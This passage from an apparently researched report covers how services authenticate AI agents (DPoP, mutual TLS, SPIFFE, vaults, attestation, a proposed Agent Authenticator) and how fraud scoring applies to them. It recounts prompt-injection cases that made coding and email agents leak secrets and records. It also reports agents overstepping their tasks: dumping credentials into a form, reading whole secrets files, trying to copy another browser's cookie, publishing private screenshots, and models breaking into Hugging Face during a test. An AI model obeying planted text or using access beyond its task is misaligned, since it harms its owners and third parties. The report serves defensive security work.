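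Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically when the text arrived, while GitHub's Copilot started only after the victim assigned it the issue. The agents had access to secrets, such as API keys, and to tools that could run commands, and they published the secrets through GitHub itself. A security tool that watched for connections to an unknown server would therefore have found little. The leaked key appeared in a review finding or a log entry, where a code-review agent is supposed to write.

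All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team between $100 and $1,337. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one of the tools the attack had used. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions, while GitHub classed the problem as a known limitation of the design. Guan objected that Anthropic's and Google's changes left the agents with far more tools than their jobs required. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, although he had not attempted a full bypass.

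Planted text can look like an ordinary request to a coworker rather than an instruction to a machine. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a test by the security company Varonis in which an OpenClaw agent received an email from someone posing as a colleague. The sender claimed to be working remotely on a presentation and asked for the latest customer export. The agent sent records on 247 business customers, including contract dates and revenue. An employee might have made the same mistake, and in either case the mail system would have recorded a message with an attachment from a legitimate account.

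### Overreach with no attacker

An agent can also expose or exceed its access while trying to do what its principal asked. Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute that tested agents with its Korean counterpart, argues that data leakage without an adversary is a distinct problem. It notes that most work on agent safety has focused on deliberate misuse and dangerous capabilities.

In Okta's simplest test, Kirk and Daly built a mock website for a pie business, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details. They told an OpenClaw agent to fill in the form. The agent put its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens. Its standing instructions mentioned that it had a tool for managing credentials, but nobody had asked it to reveal any.

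The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose developers had removed the usual restrictions, so the result is poor evidence about the agents most companies use. It does show that one wrongly filled form field can expose a credential. The pie website would have received a GitHub token in the email field, and GitHub would have received nothing.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from ordinary work that may be more typical. The security company NordLayer found it with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the GitLab access token it needed. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

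The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to the outside company that ran the model. When it later encountered a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. In one session the assistant recognised that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them.

GitLab would have recorded its token being used for the job it was issued to do. The human resources system might have received no request, since the assistant had read that system's token without using it. The only unusual traffic was the text sent to the model provider, and any coding assistant that runs on an outside model sends such text all day.

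Agents may also look for another way to get access when the obvious one fails. Kirk and Daly asked an agent to search X on a computer that was logged in to a test account. The agent opened a separate browser profile that lacked the session cookie, then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookie from the other browser. The attempt failed because of technical errors. If it had worked, X would have received a valid session cookie from a new browser on the same machine. The account's owner might have been happy with the result, or might have kept the profiles separate for a reason.

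In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the most serious case so far, in which its models used stolen credentials and other methods to break into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

### When permission outlives its reason

An agent's overstepping is easier to identify when someone has set a clear limit, but often the only limit on record is an approval from months ago. Ding and colleagues warn of stale authorization, in which a token remains valid after the consent that justified it has ended, and of permission drift, in which the agent uses a permission granted for one operation to perform another.

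Both could happen to the accounts agent. Suppose the company moves its invoices to a new system in July and no longer wants the agent in the mailbox, but nobody revokes the token. The next time the agent opens the mailbox, it does so without the company's consent, although the mail provider still has a valid approval on file. Or suppose that in August a colleague asks the agent to find out from the mailbox why a supplier is unhappy with a member of staff. The finance manager approved reading mail to find invoices, but the provider recorded only "read mail", so it cannot tell that the purpose has changed.

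In a test by Okta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an IT helpdesk administrator. The agent's owner had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, which let the agent fetch a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker through a Telegram bot without a new permission request.

Coding agents collect such approvals quickly. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that when a developer approves a command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command in a file and runs it without asking in future. If the command contains a password or token, that is saved too. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, and 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

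Restarting an agent can let it reuse a permission that it has already used up. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that resume from a saved checkpoint after a failure. The resumed agent rewrites its requests, often in slightly different words, so the receiving service may treat a repeated request as a new one. If the accounts agent paid a supplier and then resumed from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it could pay again under an approval meant for a single payment, and both orders would appear valid to the payment service. Checking a record of completed actions, kept outside the checkpoint, before repeating any of them would prevent this.

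Researchers have given these problems little attention. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 72 dealt with what authorises an agent's stored information to influence an action. They found almost nothing on revoking a token once the authority behind it has lapsed, or on tracing which credential permitted which external effect. Long-established company IT practices, such as regular access reviews, address some of these problems, but the survey covered research on agents and may not have captured them.

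### Two causes behind the same log

A hijacked agent and an overreaching one can leave almost the same record. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers a leak that the security company Glow discovered in 2026. The leak closely resembles the GitHub MCP demonstration, but no attacker was involved.

Developers often attach screenshots to a pull request to show reviewers what has changed. People can do this on GitHub's website, but agents work through a command-line tool that had no such function for private repositories. Many agents instead placed the images in a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request. This made more than 13,000 private images public, some of them showing client information and financial data. At one organisation, agents saved the method as a reusable skill, and many then applied it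 to every development task.

| | **GitHub MCP demonstration** | **Leaked screenshots** |
|---|---|---|
| **Access used** | The owner's own valid token | The developer's or company's own valid access |
| **What GitHub could record** | Private material appears in a public repository | Private material appears in a public repository |
| **What caused it** | An issue written by an outsider | A missing function in a tool |
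| **What removes the cause** | Keeping private data away from an agent that reads strangers' text | An approved private place for images, and deletion of the saved skill |

Some measures help in both cases. A token that cannot write to public repositories would have blocked both leaks, and the owner has to take down the published material whoever caused it. If an outsider planted text, the owner should also assume that someone hostile has the data, find out which other agents read the same text, and stop the affected agent until the text is gone. If the agent was only finishing its task, there is nobody to shut out, and replacing its credentials would achieve little because it would do the same thing with the new ones. NordLayer, for example, needed to replace the passwords its coding assistant had exposed, but the new ones would have been exposed too if they had gone into the same file.

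A service may not detect that an agent was involved, because an agent that uses a developer's token looks like the developer. Ganesan lists this among the recurring failures in such incidents. In the screenshot leak, 93% of the images were in repositories under the developer's username rather than the company's account, so someone reading GitHub's records could reasonably have blamed a careless employee.

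A single payment by the accounts agent could raise the same question. Suppose the agent pays a regular supplier's invoice into a bank account it has never paid before. An attacker may have planted the new account number in the invoice, or the agent may have picked the wrong one of two genuine numbers on the page. In either case, the payment service receives a valid order, within the limit, to pay a new account. The invoice would probably show which happened, but it is in the mailbox, which the payment service can't access.

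If the company has kept records of both what the agent read and what it did, it can compare them. Even then, the agent's explanation is weak evidence. One agent in the screenshot leak gave a detailed and apparently honest account of why it had made the images public, but an attacker can plant an innocent-sounding reason as easily as an instruction. If the planted text came from a web page, the attacker may also have changed the page since the agent read it.

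## How can a service check that the caller is the agent it enrolled?

The mail provider checks the agent's token but not who is presenting it, so a stolen copy works. Proof of possession adds that second check. The agent holds a secret cryptographic key, the provider ties the token to that key, and each request must include fresh evidence that the caller has the key.

The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't produce new ones. The agent can therefore prove that it holds the private key without sending it to anyone. A bearer token lacks this protection because the agent has to send the token itself to every service that accepts it.

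### DPoP, step by step

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to OAuth tokens. It defines a small signed message, called a proof, that the agent attaches to each web request.

In March, the agent's software creates a key pair. When it requests its first access token from the authorization server, it includes a proof that contains the public key and is signed with the private key. The server checks the signature and computes a fingerprint of the public key with SHA-256, which turns any input into a short string that no other input can feasibly produce. It then writes the fingerprint into the access token or stores it for resource servers to look up.

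For every later request, the agent signs a new proof containing:

- the public key
- the request's method (such as GET, to fetch something, or POST, to submit something) and its web address
- the time
- a random identifier that the agent never reuses
- the SHA-256 hash of the access token
- a nonce, if the server has supplied one (an unpredictable value that the server changes from time to time)

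The resource server must make twelve checks. Several concern format, such as whether the request has exactly one proof and whether the agent has included its private key by mistake. The important ones compare the proof with the token and the request. The signature must verify with the public key in the proof, and that key's fingerprint must match the one recorded for the token. The hash, method and address in the proof must match what the server received, and the proof should be at most a few minutes old. A server can also store the identifiers it has received and reject repeats, though this is difficult when several machines answer at one address without sharing their records.

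Suppose somebody turns on detailed logging in September to trace a fault, and the agent's mail token ends up in a log that an outsider can read. Ping Identity's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* describes a similar case with an agent that looks up customer records. If the outsider tries the token from another machine without a proof, it fails, because a provider that supports DPoP must refuse a key-bound token sent as an ordinary bearer token. The outsider can create a new key pair and sign a well-formed proof, but the new key's fingerprint doesn't match the one the token is bound to. Copying an old proof from the same log doesn't help either, because the proof soon expires and covers only one address.

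The thief therefore needs the private key too. If the agent's software keeps the key in a file beside the token, an infostealer can take both, and DPoP provides little protection. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, can prevent this because it can create a key and sign with it but does not export it.

Refresh tokens need particular care in an agent that runs for months. DPoP ties a refresh token to the client program's key only if the program has no credentials of its own. A program with credentials must present them at each renewal, and DPoP relies on that check to protect the refresh token. But if the credentials are a secret string stored on the same server as the refresh token, a thief who copies both could obtain new access tokens tied to the thief's own key. The agent can avoid this by identifying itself with a key held in hardware.

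Malicious code inside the agent's software can misuse the key without copying it. It can request signatures while the agent is online, or prepare proofs with future dates and send them out for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. A nonce prevents proofs from being prepared in advance because nobody can predict its future value. DPoP also doesn't sign the body of a request, which may include a payment's amount and recipient, and relies on the encrypted connection to protect it in transit.

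The largest gap in 2026 is adoption. A service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary one, so a thief can still use it there. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) build on the standard for bearer tokens. The protocol's July revision made six changes to authorization, as Tabata describes, but none requires key-bound tokens. The change that concerns "binding" only forbids a client from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. Ganesan mentions an MCP extension for DPoP, but both the extension and MCP authorization itself are optional.

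Louck and colleagues found that two other agent protocols, A2A and ACP, also rely on bearer tokens. Many connections don't use OAuth. According to Token Security research reported by Help Net Security, agentic chatbots use hard-coded credentials for 51% of their external actions, and DPoP can't protect those credentials. DPoP also works only over HTTP. In *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework*, Nandakumar and Jennings (2025) proposed extending it to other protocols, but their draft expired in March 2026.

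### Certificates, browsers and vaults

Certificate-bound tokens provide similar protection at the level of the connection. When a program opens an encrypted connection, normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then accepts the token only over a connection opened with the certificate the token is bound to. Fett and colleagues note that this can protect the whole message more strongly than DPoP does, but client certificates are awkward to use in a browser.

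Google Cloud already does this for agents. According to its *Agent Identity overview*, each agent receives a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically, and the agent's tokens for Google's own services work only with that certificate. Beyond Google's agent gateway, the agent uses DPoP. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a check that the agent is using mutual TLS. Google's standard Python libraries request bound tokens by default when certificates are present, according to its *Authenticate your AI agents*. The feature is generally available on Google's Agent Runtime, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*.

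The name in such a certificate follows SPIFFE, the standard that SPIRE implements. SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, its own identity instead of a shared account. It is the most mature of these tools. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only SPIFFE as ready for production. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Ping Identity and other companies, proposes combining workload identity with OAuth for agents instead of inventing new protocols.

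A workload identity shows which program is calling, but in Google's version the identity is tied to the resource that hosts the agent. If an administrator deletes the accounts agent and deploys an exact copy under the same name, the copy gets a new identity and none of the old permissions. The identity presumably stays the same if a colleague rewrites the agent's instructions without moving it. Otsuka and colleagues similarly observe that SPIFFE authenticates the container, not its content.

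Malware on a computer can usually read the browser's cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that no software can reliably prevent this on any operating system. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a separate defence for browser sessions, therefore makes stolen cookies expire quickly. At sign-in, Chrome creates a key in the computer's security chip, and the website issues short-lived cookies. When a cookie expires, Chrome must sign with the key to get a new one. A thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it.

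DBSC reached Chrome on Windows in 2026, and macOS support was rolling out by September. In May, Google announced that DBSC would be on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Google reports a significant fall in session theft where DBSC is in use but gives no figure. The security service Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September, and about three weeks later 67.7% of its active sessions were using it (Helme, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026). Helme points out that Report URI's users are mostly developers and security professionals, so an ordinary website might see a lower share.

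Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that the check shows a user is on the same device throughout a session, but not that the device was the right one at sign-in. Google is working on letting websites tie a session to a key they already trust. The accounts agent would benefit only if its suppliers' websites offered DBSC and its server had a suitable browser and security chip.

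A token vault takes a different approach and keeps secrets away from the agent. The agent identifies itself to the vault, which holds the API keys and OAuth tokens for outside services. In one arrangement of Google's vault, the gateway decrypts a user's credential as the request passes through, so the agent never has the raw secret and can't paste it into a web form. Simpler vaults just give the credential to the agent when it asks. Google's vault was still in preview when the company announced general availability on Agent Runtime.

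A vault gives the outside service no new evidence about who is calling. The service still receives the same bearer token, as Ganesan points out, and a copy of that token still works anywhere. A vault that serves many customers is also the sort of "credential warehouse" that attracted the thieves in the Drift and Composio cases.

### Evidence about the machine

A valid signature shows that the caller can use a key, but not whether the key is stored in a security chip or a text file, or what software is using it. Remote attestation provides some of that information. The service, or a verifier working for it, sends a random value to the agent's machine. The machine's hardware signs a report containing that value and details such as the fingerprint of the software it loaded, and the service or verifier compares the report with what it expected. The random value prevents anyone from reusing an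 old report.

The strongest versions run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. An operator can then release the agent's keys only to a machine running the expected software. Cloud providers and chip makers already sell the hardware for this. Services would still have to understand several vendors' formats, and Ganesan proposes reducing these to four levels, ranging from a key held in software to hardware that protects both the key and the agent's code.

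Even the highest level covers only what the hardware measured. An invoice in the mailbox is data, not part of the software image, so the fingerprint doesn't change when the agent reads it.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026, combines hardware-held keys, attestation and human approval. It is modeled on the passkey, which lets a person log in with a key held on a phone or computer instead of a password. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser, rather than the person, identifies the site, which protects people from fake login pages. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because a person has to approve every use, usually with a fingerprint or PIN.

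In the design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The language model never has access to the keys. Before a key works, the finance manager uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The accounts agent's mandate might let it read the invoice mailbox and pay existing suppliers until the end of December, but require approval for any new bank account. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, the other agent's mandate can only be narrower than its own.

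When the agent tries to use the payment service, the service sends a random challenge. The runtime, the software that launched the agent and controls its network connections, takes the service's address from the live connection. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge, the address and the requested action together. The payment service verifies all this and issues a short-lived token that uses DPoP. If the action needs approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the manager's signature covers only that action.

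The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature. Suppose an instruction planted in an invoice sends the accounts agent to an imitation of the payment website. The authenticator has no key for the imitation, and the real site would reject a signature made for it.

Each signature also includes a counter that must increase every time. Suppose a thief clones the agent's key after signature 412. The thief signs number 413 and gets in. When the real agent later signs number 413, the service detects that the counter hasn't increased and revokes the credential. The counter doesn't show which copy belongs to the thief, and if the agent is idle all weekend, the theft may go undetected until Monday. The counter is a backup, because a key held in hardware shouldn't be possible to clone.

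No full implementation of the Agent Authenticator exists. Ganesan has not measured its speed or usability, and the security analysis is informal. He judges from the incident reports that the design would have blocked three of five known incidents and contained the other two. He also notes that on ordinary computers, most operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator has to rely on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat.

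### Agents in a person's browser

These mechanisms work best when the agent has its own credentials. Some agents instead act inside a browser where a person has already logged in. If the finance manager asks a browser agent to tidy up supplier records on the payment service's website, the browser sends the manager's cookie with every request. A device-bound session also passes the service's check, because the manager and the agent are on the same device.

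Token Security, which sells identity products for agents, built an agent called Rehearsal that answers questions about the company's platform by opening pages, setting filters and filling in forms in the user's tab. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), the company explains that it tells customers to give agents their own identities, limited access and separate records, and that Rehearsal broke all three rules by default. The session cookie doesn't show whether the user or the agent is acting, so the server can't tell their clicks apart.

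Token could fix this because it owned both the agent and the website. Rehearsal now signals to the platform when it is in control, and the platform dims and locks the page while the agent works. The platform records every action the agent attempts, including blocked ones. Rehearsal has fewer rights than its user, so it can't change dashboards, fill in secret fields or save anything without approval.

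An agent on somebody else's website has none of these arrangements, and each available measure covers only part of the problem. Chrome requires a person's approval before its agent makes a payment, and Microsoft lets administrators allow agentic browsing site by site, but neither company describes a way for the browser to signal to the website that an agent is in control. WebMCP, a draft from Google and Microsoft, lets a website offer its functions to agents as labelled tools, but these still run with the user's full rights. Web Bot Auth, an IETF draft, lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify which agent sent them, but it doesn't cover the person the agent is acting for.

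Companies can act without waiting for these drafts. Playtech.ro's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție* summarises Token's advice, which includes finding out which agentic browsers and extensions staff already use and asking software suppliers whether their logs distinguish agents from people. Token also recommends asking for explicit approval or a passkey before deletions and payments. For a long-running agent like the accounts agent, a separate login on each supplier's website would be simpler, if the supplier allows it.

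### What gets past every check

| | **What the check establishes** | **Credential theft** | **Session hijacking** | **Hijacked agent** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DPoP or certificate-bound token** | The caller can use the right key | Stops it unless the thief also gets the key | Stops an outsider without the key, but not orders through a captured command channel | Passes |
| **Device-bound browser session** | The browser is on the same device | A copied cookie soon expires | Ends a copied session, but not control of the browser itself | Passes |
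| **Workload identity (SPIFFE)** | Which program is calling | Short-lived certificates limit a thief's time | Does not stop orders through a captured command channel | Passes |
| **Token vault** | Nothing new for the outside service | Can keep secrets off the agent's machine; a copied token still works | Does not stop it | Passes, but may have no secret to reveal |
| **Remote attestation** | What software and hardware are running | Can withhold keys from the wrong machine | Does not stop it | Passes |
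| **Agent Authenticator (design only)** | The right key, within limits a person signed | Should stop it | Limits the orders an outsider can give | Passes within its mandate |

A hijacked agent passes these checks because it signs with its own key. If the accounts agent follows a planted line about a new bank account, it writes a payment order, and its software attaches a proof. The key, token and address are correct and the time is recent, so all twelve of the payment service's checks succeed. Signing the request body too would not help, because the agent itself wrote the false account number. The checks also don't stop an outsider who gives orders through the owner's Telegram account, because the agent signs the resulting requests.

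Authenticating an agent doesn't show whether it is behaving properly. A person with a valid staff card can also steal from the office, but an agent is more likely than a person to change its aims because of text it reads, such as a sentence in an invoice.

These mechanisms can still reduce the harm a hijacked agent does if the agent has its own identity and narrow authority. Suppose the payment service lets the accounts agent pay only bank accounts already on file, up to $5,000 at a time and $20,000 a day. A payment to the planted account number would then fail, and an attacker who found another trick could misdirect at most $20,000 a day. If the agent used the finance manager's login instead, the limit would be whatever the manager can pay. Ganesan similarly argues that mandates would not prevent the GitHub MCP attack but would confine the agent to the repositories its owner had named.

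A separate identity also lets the company suspend the accounts agent without stopping every program that shares its key. Google Cloud's logs name both the agent and the user when one acts for the other, so an investigator can tell whose action to examine. Key-bound tokens also help narrow down the cause. If a strange payment order is signed with a hardware-held key, a copied token is an unlikely explanation, and the investigator can start with what the agent read and who was giving it instructions.

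Narrow authority takes work to maintain. Someone has to choose the limits and revise them when the job changes, and a manager who receives forty approval requests a day may stop reading them. Ganesan acknowledges that this needs testing with real users. Some fraud would also fit within any limits that still let the agent do its job. For example, a supplier already on file might submit an inflated invoice for $4,800, and the payment service could flag it only by examining the payment itself.

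## How does fraud detection watch a session, and what carries over to agents?

Banks already have to judge payments made with the right credentials, because thieves often log in with a customer's real password. Fraud teams call this account takeover. A correct password doesn't show who is using it, so they compare everything else about the session with a baseline, a record of the customer's past behavior.

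Suppose the finance manager has a personal bank account. The manager usually logs in from home or the office, on one of two devices, and pays the same dozen people. At three o'clock one morning, somebody enters the right password from a network the manager has never used, goes straight to the payments page and adds a new payee. The bank's software collects these facts during the session and combines them into a risk score. The bank allows the payment if the score is low and refuses it if the score is high. For a score in between, the bank requires a step-up, which is stronger proof of identity, such as a code from the manager's phone.

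Some warning signs appear at login and others only later. Microsoft's list for human users includes a sign-in from a new country and a suspicious mail-forwarding rule, which an intruder can set up only after getting in.

### From Unix commands to login scores

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested an early version of this idea on commands typed into the Unix operating system. They wanted to detect masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users, chose 50 as targets, and inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands into the targets' records. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. Six methods then scored every later block of 100 commands and raised an alarm when the score crossed a threshold.

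One method looked for commands the user had never typed, with extra weight for those that few other people typed. Other methods looked at the order of commands. In one case, a masquerader repeatedly typed sed, ln and sh, which the real user had also typed. But the real user had never gone from sed to ln or from ln to sh, so the methods that examined order gave high scores, while the one that looked for new commands gave a low score.

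One of the methods that examined command order had the highest recall, catching 69% of the masqueraders' blocks, but it also flagged 6.7% of the legitimate ones. The method that looked for new commands flagged only 1.4% of legitimate blocks and caught 39% of the masqueraders'. The researchers aimed for a 1% false positive rate with four of the methods, but none achieved it. They made the test hard on purpose by using ordinary colleagues' commands, which probably resemble the victim's more than a thief's would. *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, a follow-up by Maxion and Townsend, still described the approach's success as limited.

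Websites had more success with logins, though for years they kept their methods secret. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) was the first public evaluation of a system that scores how suspicious a login is, and it used real LinkedIn logins. The system scores only attempts with the correct password. Using six months of history and only two facts about each attempt, the network address and the browser's user-agent string, it ranked 89% of the known takeover attempts among the most suspicious 10% of all attempts. Most people in that 10% were presumably real customers, so asking them for further proof of identity makes more sense than shutting them out.

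The score divides by how often the user has logged in from an address, so an address the user has never used before would require dividing by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore assign a small probability to unseen addresses, with more for those at the user's usual internet provider than for those in a new country. A login from a different café in the same city gets a slightly higher score, and one from another continent gets a much higher score.

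### Adding up the evidence

The score is a likelihood ratio, which is how often a signal appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in legitimate sessions. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both and provides no evidence. If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds of an attack after the signals = odds before × first ratio × second ratio × …

This example uses invented numbers and assumes the signals are independent. One session in 1,000 is an attack, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. A network that is new for the account appears in 40% of attacks and 2% of legitimate sessions, a ratio of 20. A new payee appears in 50% of attacks and 5% of legitimate sessions, a ratio of 10. Half of all attacks happen at night, compared with 10% of a person's legitimate sessions, a ratio of 5. The second pair of columns applies to an agent that works around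 the clock. Half of its legitimate sessions also happen at night, so its ratio for that signal is 1.

| **Signal added** | **Ratio, person** | **Chance of attack, person** | **Ratio, agent** | **Chance of attack, agent** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.1% | | 0.1% |
| New network | 20 | 2% | 20 | 2% |
| New payee | 10 | 17% | 10 | 17% |
| Active at night | 5 | 50% | 1 | 17% |

After the first two signals, the odds of an attack are 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. Night-time activity raises the odds to 1,000 to 999, or about even, for the person. It doesn't change them for the agent, because the agent's legitimate sessions are as likely as attacks to happen at night.

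The bank then needs two thresholds. Suppose it approves anything below 5%, refuses anything above 40%, and asks for stronger proof in between. It would approve a session from a new network, ask for stronger proof when the new payee appears, and refuse the person's payment once it takes the hour into account. The agent's payment would stay in the middle band, but the agent has no phone to receive a code, so the request would have to go to the finance manager, who may be asleep.

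Real signals are rarely independent. If the finance manager flies to Tokyo, the trip causes both the new network and the activity at 3 a.m. bank time, so multiplying 20 by 5 counts the trip twice. Freeman and colleagues assume independence anyway, because any particular combination of address and browser is too rare to measure. If a site has enough confirmed takeovers, they suggest training a statistical model on them to weight the signals.

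They also assume that attackers don't imitate the particular customer. This is reasonable for a thief trying a long list of stolen passwords, but it fails for a hijacked agent, which sends its requests from its usual machine. In the invented figures, 60% of attacks and 98% of legitimate sessions come from a familiar network, so a familiar network has a ratio of about 0.6 and lowers the score. If a hijacked agent adds a new payee from its usual network, the calculation gives a 0.6% chance of attack, and the bank approves the payment. The score is misleading because the attack figures describe thieves, who log in from unfamiliar networks more often than a hijacked agent does.

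### Human signals on an agent's account

Some systems recognise people by the intervals between their keystrokes. Freeman and colleagues report that, even for humans, biometric methods of this kind performed poorly on very large numbers of users and raised privacy worries. The accounts agent mostly sends requests directly to other programs, which involves no typing. When it fills in a supplier's web form, any rhythm comes from browser-automation software that many other agents also use. Human typing could still reveal a thief who copied the agent's cookie and used the supplier's website by hand, because a program normally fills in the forms.

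**Device.** A person may keep the same laptop for years, but an agent's operator may replace the machine image every night. Otsuka and colleagues note that a single agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. These instances may all describe themselves the same way, and a thief can copy the description. Older rules can also flag legitimate agents. Freeman and colleagues mention reputation systems that label certain client programs as command-line tools, which is useful when the customer should be a person with a browser, but a legitimate agent may well use the same kind of software. For agents, a hardware-held key is much better evidence of the device than anything the software reports about itself.

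**Location.** A login from London followed an hour later by one from Singapore is suspicious for a person, who can't travel that fast, but normal for an agent with instances in both cities. Cloud addresses are also weak evidence of identity because a thief can rent one from the same provider, as the Drift thief did. The company can improve this signal by sending all of the agent's traffic through one fixed address. Location then works better for the agent than for a person, because people travel. It still can't reveal a hijacked agent, which uses the same address.

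An agent with a fixed schedule has unusual hours, although they may differ from a person's. If it runs only at night, for instance, activity at noon is suspicious. The time of day provides little evidence for an agent that runs whenever an invoice arrives, and night-time activity means nothing for one that works around the clock.

People pause to read, so a visitor who moves as fast as fifty pages a minute is probably a program. That speed test would flag every agent. A service can instead compare an agent's speed with its past speed, provided that has been steady. METR's staff, for instance, missed three weeks of heavy use of a stolen key because their normal use was so erratic.

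### What to watch instead

An agent's actions are better evidence than how it logs in. The table gives examples of what might look odd for the accounts agent.

| **Signal** | **Odd behaviour for the accounts agent** | **Who could record it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools and their order** | It pays an invoice without looking up the supplier first | The company |
| **Resources touched** | It opens a payroll folder | The service that holds the folder |
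| **Arguments** | It searches the mailbox for "password" instead of "invoice" | The company and the mail provider |
| **Spending** | It pays a supplier six times the usual amount | The payment service |
| **Data volume** | It exports the whole supplier list to check one address | The database |
| **Delegation** | It gives a second agent the right to make payments | The company, if it tracks such grants |
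| **Agreement with the task** | It pays somebody who has sent no invoice | The company, which has both the invoices and the payments |

An agent's sequence of tool calls is the closest equivalent to the sequence of commands in the Unix experiment. Reading an email, changing a bank account number and making a payment may each be routine for the accounts agent, but it may never have done all three in a row. The agent's owner can also record arguments, which are the details of each call, such as the account number in a payment order. Schonlau and colleagues left out the arguments to Unix commands to protect users' privacy. For an agent, an argument may be the only difference between a fraudulent payment and a normal one, though logging invoices and emails also raises privacy problems.

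Fraud detection needs to compare payment amounts with each agent's own baseline, because a single limit for all agents would be too tight for some and too loose for others. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, set each simulated agent's limit at between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending. A five-cent payment can therefore exceed one agent's limit and be normal for another.

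Srivastava and Paul also found that the session, the usual unit for account-takeover detection, may not be available. In the real payment data they used, only 0.47% of payments carried a session identifier, while all carried an agent identifier. The data came from six agents, one of which made over 80% of the payments, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere. Still, when a task runs from Friday to Monday across three services, the agent identifier is a more natural label for the agent's history than any single session. A new agent has no history, however, and a service that refused every agent without one would turn away all its new customers.

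Adding detectors increases the share of legitimate traffic that gets flagged. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of legitimate traffic, would together send 47% of it for review, close to the 52% expected if the detectors were independent. They therefore set the threshold on the combined score. Human review also has to be worth its price. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and reviewing one payment cost 143 times as much, or about a dollar. A dollar is little to spend on checking a $5,000 invoice, but a service can't ask a person to check thousands of payments of less than a cent.

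Some signals in the table don't need statistics. A payment outside the agent's written authority is wrong even if the agent has made a hundred like it. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) proposes a design that keeps the two kinds of evidence separate until the last step. A fraud model estimates risk from amounts, timing, merchants, past activity and facts about the agent. Separate controls check the agent's identity, spending limit and scope of authority. The system then combines the results and approves the payment, sends it for review or rejects it.

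### More regular than a person, and less

In some ways, an agent should be easier to profile than a person. The accounts agent has one job, a handful of tools and a fixed set of services, and its activity doesn't vary with new hobbies or holiday shopping as a person's does. Schonlau and colleagues observe that unusual behaviour is generally easier to spot in a uniform group than in a diverse one, so a company that runs forty copies of the same agent could compare each copy with the other thirty-nine.

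The agent's route through a task is less predictable. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, calls agents "unpredictable" in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents have no stable behavioural identifier comparable to a fingerprint, because the same input can produce different outputs and configuration changes alter behaviour. Given the same invoice twice, the accounts agent might start by looking up the supplier one time and by searching for the order number the next. A badly scanned page might lead it to try five tools it rarely uses.

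The two observations are compatible because an agent's overall pattern, such as which services it uses and how much it spends in a month, is likely to be steadier than the exact sequence of its calls. A detector that relies on the overall pattern should raise fewer false alarms, but it may miss a hijacking that consists of one wrong payment. A detector that examines every step has a better chance of catching that payment but will also flag more harmless detours. An edited instruction or a new model version can suddenly change both the overall pattern and the sequence of calls, sometimes in every copy of the agent at once.

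### What Microsoft's system detects

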